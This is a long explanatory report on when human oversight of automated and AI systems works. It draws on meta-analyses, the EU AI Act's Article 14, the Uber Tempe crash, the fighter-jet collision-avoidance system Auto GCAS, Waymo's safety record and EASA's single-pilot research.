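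Better records would help, but rescues are hard to recognise. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers, who could describe specific occasions when they had adapted to trouble but saw little reason to report them because adapting was part of the job. Flight data can also be hard to interpret. In a study of more than 10 million arrivals at American airports, only 12.4% of flights kept fully to the published height and route, but flight tracks alone don't show whether a crew deviated for a good reason, such as avoiding a storm, or through carelessness.

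### Adding a person to an AI

Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by giving the same task to people alone, to an AI alone, and to people with the AI's help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size:

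| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person did not usually improve on the AI's results. The last row is the most relevant to a human last line of defence, because it compares an AI that someone checks with the same AI unchecked. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a last line of defence would.

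One of the experiments shows both patterns, with the AI equally accurate in each. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73%, and the two together were right 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. In terms of the earlier formula, they correct more of its errors and spoil fewer of its right answers. With the hotel reviews, for example, if people corrected nine of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 reviews, they must have spoiled 13 of its 73 right answers to end up at 69.

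The comparison with the better of the two is somewhat harsh, because an organisation may not know in advance which is better, and picking the higher score afterwards favours whichever got lucky. But luck probably doesn't explain a difference of half a standard deviation. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular job.

The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the far fewer experiments that also tested the AI alone, they again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The combination did better when people and the AI handled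 different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the first analysis, people need to learn in order to do better. This is plausible, but people can learn when to overrule an AI only if they find out which of its answers were wrong.

Clinical studies have found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a review by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies in health care. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start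 dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two.

Doctors can waste an AI's advice by trusting it too little as well as too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its advice too little weight. In other settings, the person changes the result very little. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* found that AI alone detected 89% of fractures, people with AI detected 88%, and people alone detected 83%. The one-point gap between AI alone and people with AI is not meaningful, because these figures come from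 different sets of studies, only three of which tested people with AI.

The evidence on large language models, which power most current chatbots, is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Its estimate of how much the models improved clinicians' accuracy used just two of those studies and was compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always help.

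The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that once an AI consistently outperforms people, having them correct its errors is likely to make its performance worse. According to Medical Economics, they acknowledged that most of their evidence came from simulated cases. One of them runs an AI health company and another invests in it.

Their argument is sound for average accuracy, but a last line of defence exists mainly to stop rare, severe errors. A doctor who wrongly overrides the AI on ten minor decisions but prevents one fatal overdose has made the decisions less accurate overall and probably done more good than harm. Few experiments include enough severe errors to measure this. On the other hand, participants usually worked with an AI that was often wrong, which should have kept them more alert than someone checking an AI that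 seldom fails.

Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the chest X-ray experiment, proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they themselves were unsure. This would stop clinicians from overruling the AI when it is confident and right. But no clinician would see its confident mistakes, so a hospital would first need to know how often the AI is confident and dangerously wrong.

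## What do laws requiring human oversight achieve, and who is blamed when it fails?

Some organisations put a person in charge of an AI system's decisions because the law requires it, whether or not that person improves the decisions. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many of the systems that employers use to choose job applicants, banks to score borrowers and police to investigate crimes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

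### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the overseer to:

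- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

Providers have to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system that ranks job applicants may not need a stop button. The rule is stricter for systems that recognise people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Requiring separate checks is sensible, because working in pairs did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiments.

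Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into medical devices, machinery and other products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Nobody can yet measure what Article 14 achieves, so the debate relies on older laws and experiments.

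### A duty to know about one's own bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They see a mismatch because providers have the explicit duty to make overseers aware of the bias, but deployers control many of its causes, such as workload, training and working conditions.

A provider that tries to comply by adding a warning to the instructions would probably achieve little, since written reminders to verify did not help Skitka's students. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the Act requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely, and deployers should share the duty. This reading is reasonable, but the Act does not state it outright.

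Providers could also make users too distrustful. If a system constantly warns users that its answers may be wrong, they may overrule correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error to keep people in charge of decisions.

Automation bias would be hard to prove in court. One wrong approval is not enough, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Experts could look for patterns in the logs, such as approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the case. But they would also need to know what the right decisions were, and people may disagree about that.

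Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it unfair if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, women's rate is 75% of men's. An overseer who lets this pass may be deferring to the machine, or may have good reasons to think the selection was fair. Chance is also a plausible explanation for the gap, because even if every applicant had a 35% chance of selection, women's rate would fall below the threshold in more than a third of groups this size.

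### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. He found three approaches and objected to each:

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can get round the rule by having someone rubber-stamp the decisions. |
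| Let officials depart from the algorithm's advice | 14 | People are bad at judging when to depart from it. |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None of the documents defines this precisely, and the measures they suggest, such as explanations, often do not help. |

Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

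Green's second argument is that laws requiring human oversight make people comfortable with algorithms that governments should not be using. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no use unless it can change sentences, and that changing them raises the concerns the court was trying to avoid.

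Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

Green's first argument is somewhat overstated. He acknowledges a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their algorithm's errors. Also, a judge who departs from a risk score is not necessarily wrong, because the score leaves out things a judge has to consider.

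His second argument holds even if reviewers are fairly good. Suppose an agency would normally reject any algorithm that is wrong in more than 2% of cases, but accepts one that is wrong in 5% because someone will check it. To get back to 2%, the reviewers have to correct 60% of its errors without making any right answers wrong. Green's proposal would expose this problem before the agency started using the algorithm, although public approval could become a formality too.

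### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn against dismissing oversight before working out what makes it effective. They propose that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions. The AI Act covers some of these better than others:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Coverage in the AI Act | Example of failure |
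|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does, or its effects | Overriding and stopping the system; authority | A trader cannot stop a trade that takes ten microseconds. |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and how to avert it | Understanding the system and its output; competence and training | Patriot crews had little to check a classification against. |
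| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive, choose an action and carry it out | Partly covered by awareness of automation bias | A driver's mind wanders on a long, dull road. |
| Fitting intentions | A genuine wish to reduce the risk | Little direct coverage | A developer with a deadline ships code without reading it. |

Green could accept all of this conceptual argument and still reply that people seldom meet the four conditions. The argument is more useful for finding out why a particular arrangement fails. For example, the person overseeing the system may be trained but have no means of intervening, or may have a stop button but be unable to tell when to press it.

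Some measures help with one condition and harm another. People who have to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring a report for every override may stop them from overruling the system. Green lists written justification for overrides among the measures researchers should test. An employer could remove the bias towards agreement by asking for reasons for a random sample of all decisions, including approvals.

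### Dignity and the right to object

Human involvement can also serve purposes other than accuracy. Green notes that many people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm judge them, and that automated decisions can deprive them of a fair chance to object. Someone who loses a welfare benefit may deserve a hearing from a person who can consider their circumstances, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the machine. Experiments on accuracy therefore can't refute this argument.

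The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, partly reflects this view. Article 22 restricts decisions with serious effects that are based "solely" on automated processing. Where such decisions are allowed, people can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Baum and Laux observe that Article 22, as worded, concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether the oversight was effective. An official who approves every refusal without reading it might satisfy the wording of Article 22 without giving applicants a real hearing.

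The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

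Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not know how to appeal, which is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone. But reviewing appeals is much easier than checking every decision, because errors are more common among appealed cases. If 2% of decisions are wrong, and people with wrong decisions are ten times as likely to appeal, about one appeal in six concerns an error. The reviewer also hears from someone with a strong interest in pointing out the error.

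### How to test for compliance

Regulators will have to decide whether a company's oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test this. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count how many errors they catch and correct.

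Checklists take little effort, but an oversight arrangement can pass one and still not work. Anthropic's testers, for example, could refuse every dangerous command but approved most of them. Companies may not even produce the evidence needed to pass a checklist. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

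Experiments measure whether overseers catch errors, but they are expensive and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues also note that nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the results are unclear. This would save money, but a clear pass on the checklist is weak evidence that overseers catch errors, so the riskiest systems should have an experiment anyway.

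The experiment also has to resemble the real job. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as radiologists did with cancers, so a test with far more errors than the real job would overstate how well overseers catch them. The experiment should also measure how often overseers reject correct outputs.

Article 14 does not set a pass mark, which even a well-designed experiment needs. Standards bodies are working on more detailed rules. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could present almost any arrangement as compliant, especially if it justifies its choices afterwards. One possible standard would compare the harm that occurs with and without the overseer, including the harm that overseers cause by overruling correct decisions.

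Auditors should also check that the overseers' duties are clear. Gaube and colleagues applied a template for documenting oversight to four examples, including a hiring system. In the hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

### The moral crumple zone

A law that requires a company to name an overseer also gives the company someone to blame. That overseer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), calls a "moral crumple zone", a person wrongly blamed for an automated system's failure despite having limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers that hosted a talk by Elish, the moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, "at the expense of the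 nearest human operator".

Green describes a possible example of blame shifting from a system to the people overseeing it. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the companies behind the system also blamed its users, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system.

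People sometimes, but not always, blame the human more than the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome if that person's teammate was an AI than if it was another human. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one driving study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Elish's term therefore describes something that can happen, and one has to examine each case to see whether it did.

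Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had causal power, epistemic access (adequate knowledge of the situation) and self-control. Someone who lacked even one of these may be a scapegoat, while someone who had all three and did not try to prevent the harm is at least partly to blame.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB published its findings in 2019:

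| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle. |
| The next few seconds | It kept changing the classification and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path properly. |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent but held back from braking for one second. |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car. |
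| Less than 0.1 seconds | The driver took hold of the steering wheel. |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert the driver during that second. The car was going roughly 40 miles an hour, so immediate hard braking could not have prevented the collision but might have cut the impact speed to under 20.

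Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The driver had been looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the driver.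 The further factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

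The case fits Elish's idea only in part. The driver could have braked, and she could have seen Herzberg in time if she had been watching the road. Looking at a phone is also more of a choice than letting one's mind wander, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had left one person alone to watch a car that seldom needed help, and had made her the main safeguard against faults in its software. The criminal case addressed her failure but not Uber's decisions.

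After the crash, Uber made changes that the driver could not have made herself. It put a second person back in its test cars, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

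## When is it better to take the human out of the loop or reverse the roles?

Uber's safety driver had to watch a machine that seldom needed help, a job people do badly. Designers can avoid creating that job by building a machine that needs nobody to take over, or by leaving the person in control and having the machine monitor for danger, as the Volvo's emergency braking would have done if Uber had left it on.

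### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023) argue in *To automate or not to automate* that designers should leave a task with the person until a machine can do all of it. Engineers usually automate whatever they can at the time, so the person's share of the work shrinks step by step. At the stages in between, people come to depend on automation that almost never fails and are not ready when it does. Young and Stanton call their alternative the "cliff-edge" principle because the person's share stays high and then drops all at once.

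They make exceptions for functions that need little conscious thought or a faster response than people can give, such as stability control in a car. They also accept safety systems that stay in the background until needed. For everything else, they would use the technology to inform people. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. The same sensors could instead show drivers how fast they are approaching that car, which people find hard to judge.

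The principle assumes that the middle stages are worse than both ends. The experiments on degrees of automation only partly support this, because more automation usually improved routine work. The principle also assumes that a developer can reach full automation without passing through the middle stages, but in practice someone has to supervise the prototypes, as Uber's driver did. Skipping the middle stages spares customers from supervising the machine but leaves the job to test drivers, whom a company can at least train, pair up and monitor.

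The most demanding assumption is that the machine should have "perfect reliability" before it takes over. No human driver meets that standard, and waiting for it could lead to more deaths. Young and Stanton acknowledge this objection, which they take from Norman and from a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. Kalra and Groves estimated that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than people could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. For example, if 1,000 people die on the roads each year and automated cars would reduce those deaths by 10%, waiting 15 years for a perfect machine would result in 1,500 avoidable deaths.

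This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one for partial automation, because Kalra and Groves modelled cars that drive themselves, not cars that a person has to supervise. Partial automation could still save lives if it prevented more crashes than inattentive supervisors caused. But in 2024, IIHS and its sister institute studied partly automated Nissans and BMWs and found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes.

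### The machine as guard

When the roles are reversed, the person acts and the machine monitors. Fitts's group recommended this in 1951, and the ground proximity warning that Wiener and Curry discussed was an early example. Newer systems can intervene as well as sound an alarm, so their designers have to decide when a machine should overrule a person who may know what they are doing.

Automatic emergency braking compares the distance to an obstacle with the speed at which the car is approaching it. Braking early prevents more crashes, but it also interrupts drivers who were about to steer round the obstacle. Suppose that a driver can swerve two metres sideways by accelerating in that direction at 5 metres per second squared. The swerve takes √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds. If the car brakes only once it is too late to swerve, and its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, the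 results depend heavily on speed:

| Speed | Distance left when it is too late to swerve | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres a second (22 mph) | 9 metres | 7 metres | The car stops in time. |
| 30 metres a second (67 mph) | 27 metres | 64 metres | The car hits the obstacle at about 51 mph. |

At low speed, the car can wait until the driver can no longer avoid a crash and still brake in time to prevent it. At high speed, waiting that long would lead to a serious crash, but braking sooner may be unnecessary.

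In 2017, the road safety researcher Jessica Cicchino compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars that warned the driver and then braked ran into the back of another vehicle 50% less often than cars with neither feature, while cars that only gave a warning did so 27% less often. This counts against relying on information alone, since some drivers apparently do not react to a warning in time. But the cars that braked automatically were hit from behind 20% more often, perhaps because they sometimes stopped more sharply than the driver behind expected.

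Some of that braking may be unnecessary. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that they had braked for no apparent reason. Even so, designers should not aim to eliminate every false intervention. If needless braking does a fiftieth as much harm as the crash it is meant to prevent, braking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is greater than one in 51. The system could then do more good than harm even if most of its interventions were false, provided that drivers did not switch it off.

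The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) faces the same problem in fighter jets. It repeatedly works out the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If waiting any longer would leave too little room, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), its designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order, with preventing collisions last. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists many of the detailed rules behind the first two:

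| Priority | Examples of the rules |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | The system must not act if a component it relies on has failed, or if the aircraft is flying too slowly. The pilot must be able to interrupt it. |
| 2. Do not interfere | It must not act during landings. The pilot must be able to choose the level of protection or turn the system off. |
| 3. Prevent collisions | It pulls the aircraft up when a crash is imminent. |

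Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a "nuisance". Fighter pilots may fly close to the ground on purpose, and if a system for preventing crashes keeps interrupting them, they will probably turn it off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes into the ground while it is on, but annoys a tenth of pilots into switching it off. It prevents only about 88% of crashes overall, fewer than a version that prevents 90% and that everyone leaves on.

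The automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved pilots who could not have saved themselves. Air Combat Command, which trains and equips US combat air forces, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a steep turn and had less than four seconds to live when his F-16 recovered by itself. His instructor did not know at first whether the student or the software had pulled up. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page by the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

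These rescues are better documented than those by airline crews, because the system has to log every activation. Counting them still requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious but harder if the pilot was just late to pull up. AFRL estimates that crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground account for 75% of F-16 deaths, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes.

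The original MCAS kept acting on a faulty reading from one sensor. Auto GCAS, by contrast, switches itself off if it cannot confirm that its information is right. The FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction* explains that the system might otherwise fly the aircraft into the ground.

A guard does a much simpler task than a machine that does the whole job. Auto GCAS has to recognise one kind of danger and perform one manoeuvre, and it needs no information about the mission. If it fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than without it. In the barrier calculation, it adds a barrier without removing the person. This advantage would shrink if people took more risks because they felt protected. Young and Stanton cite a simulator study that raises this concern about drivers with enhanced night vision.

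### Removing the driver

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. It came close to following the cliff-edge principle. In 2017, John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said the company had dropped a partly automated motorway system after filming employees napping and putting on make-up during tests. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2023, Young and Stanton still thought machines were probably several decades from driving without a human fallback. They were too pessimistic about driving in selected cities, though no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

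By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Any vehicle's airbag inflated | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

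Waymo published these figures about itself, but it also published the underlying data. The human figure for injuries is adjusted upward because about a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the difference would still be about 74%. The result for serious crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison covers only ordinary streets. Its human drivers include drunk and drowsy ones, so it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

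IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, supports the general conclusion. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes a person would have reported.

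Neither comparison shows whether the cars are safer with or without a supervisor. A person was supervising the car in 25 of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, but Waymo discloses only its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the company can compare the two crash rates. IIHS also could not calculate crash rates for other driverless companies because they do not publish their mileage.

### What remote staff can do

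Waymo has not removed people completely. When a car's software cannot determine something, such as whether cones have closed a lane, it can send images and a question to a remote staff member, who answers or suggests a route. The software stays in control and can reject the advice, and nobody is waiting to steer or brake in an emergency.

Remote staff can help a self-driving car with problems that are confusing but not urgent, because the car can wait for an answer. They cannot prevent a sudden collision. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 67 metres in five seconds, and a remote adviser would need some of that time to understand the scene. Remote staff also mainly see the problems that a car refers to them, and a car may not request help when its software assigns high confidence to a wrong interpretation.

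Many cars can also need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff requests to confirm. Staff received too many requests to answer quickly, and some cars blocked the road while they waited. A company might need only a few staff for a large fleet on a normal day, but far more when one event affects many cars.

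### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident in San Francisco involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo trying to pass police patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them. According to Fortune, Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted.

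The DMV called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". They had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after similar incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

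This does not contradict Waymo's crash figures, which exclude freeways from the human benchmark, but it does show why a good average is not enough. A construction closure changes the road overnight, and the people working there are exposed to fast traffic. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a mistake by one is likely to recur in others, whereas one human driver's misreading of some cones tells us little about the next driver. The shared software also meant that the company could stop its whole fleet from using freeways, and it can correct every car at once. In the meantime, Waymo has put people back in the loop, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that freeway testing will continue with trained specialists.

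### One pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed taking only one pilot out of the loop, for part of the cruise on long flights. That pilot would sleep while the other stayed at the controls alone. Pilots already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, but these rests would last up to two and a half hours. Airlines could then operate some long flights with fewer pilots.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a survey of pilots, earlier research and two sets of simulator experiments. One set, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking.

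The other set used an Airbus A350 simulator. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe two situations that the pilot first had to handle alone. In one, a passenger's illness gradually worsened, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The pilot could call back the resting colleague, who returned about two minutes later but had to wait another 15 minutes before acting or helping make decisions, to allow for sleep inertia.

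The final report identifies several jobs that a second pilot does without anyone having to plan for them:

| Job of the second pilot | Problem when the other pilot is alone |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a colleague is ill or asleep | In an earlier study, colleagues noticed a subtle incapacitation after 90 seconds on average. No instrument can yet detect every kind. |
| Checking decisions | One pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the colleague returned. |
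| Helping in an emergency | Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. |
| Taking over during toilet breaks | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, and some need them more often. |

If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

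The lone pilots generally had a manageable workload when nothing was wrong, but this led to the familiar problem of having too little to do. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Cabin crew could check on the pilot about every 15 minutes, but they might notice drowsiness too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

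Some results were more reassuring. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period of single-pilot flying. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case. In the A350 trials, the "resting" pilots waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so they were not groggy.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", not that flying with a lone pilot is more dangerous. The experiments had too few participants to estimate how often anything would go wrong, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support the lone pilot. Two-pilot flying is already very safe, so it is reasonable to make manufacturers prove that flying with one would be as safe. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot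 Ops* reports that EASA has paused work on the rules until cockpit systems can match the safety of a second pilot.

The proposal also does the opposite of what the cliff-edge principle recommends, because the aircraft still needs a human to step in, but that person is alone, bored and possibly half asleep. Young and Stanton cite ergonomists who call for aviation to move straight to full autonomy instead. This would avoid the problem, but aircraft would have to handle every emergency without a pilot.

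### Conditions that favour each arrangement

The case for removing or repositioning the person depends mainly on whether the machine can stop safely, how much time there is to act, whether anyone can measure its reliability, and how often it meets something new:

| Task | Safe stop | Time to act | Measurable reliability | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Usually | About a second | Yes, from crash records | Few, because the job is narrow |
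| Pulling up a fighter jet | No, but a climb is usually safe | A few seconds | Yes, from logged activations | Few, because the terrain is mapped |
| Driving a taxi in a city | Usually | From a fraction of a second to minutes | Yes, after millions of miles | Many, but often at low speed |
| Driving a taxi on a freeway | Harder | Often a few seconds | Not yet, from the published data | Fewer, but at high speed |
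| Flying an airliner in cruise | No | From seconds to hours | Only after a very large number of flights | Rare, but potentially fatal |

A safe stop matters most for removing the person, because it gives the machine a fallback when it cannot handle a situation and gives remote staff time to help. If there is no safe stop but one simple manoeuvre handles most of the danger, a machine can act as a guard. Bainbridge's rule that the response must be automatic still holds for dangers too fast for a person.

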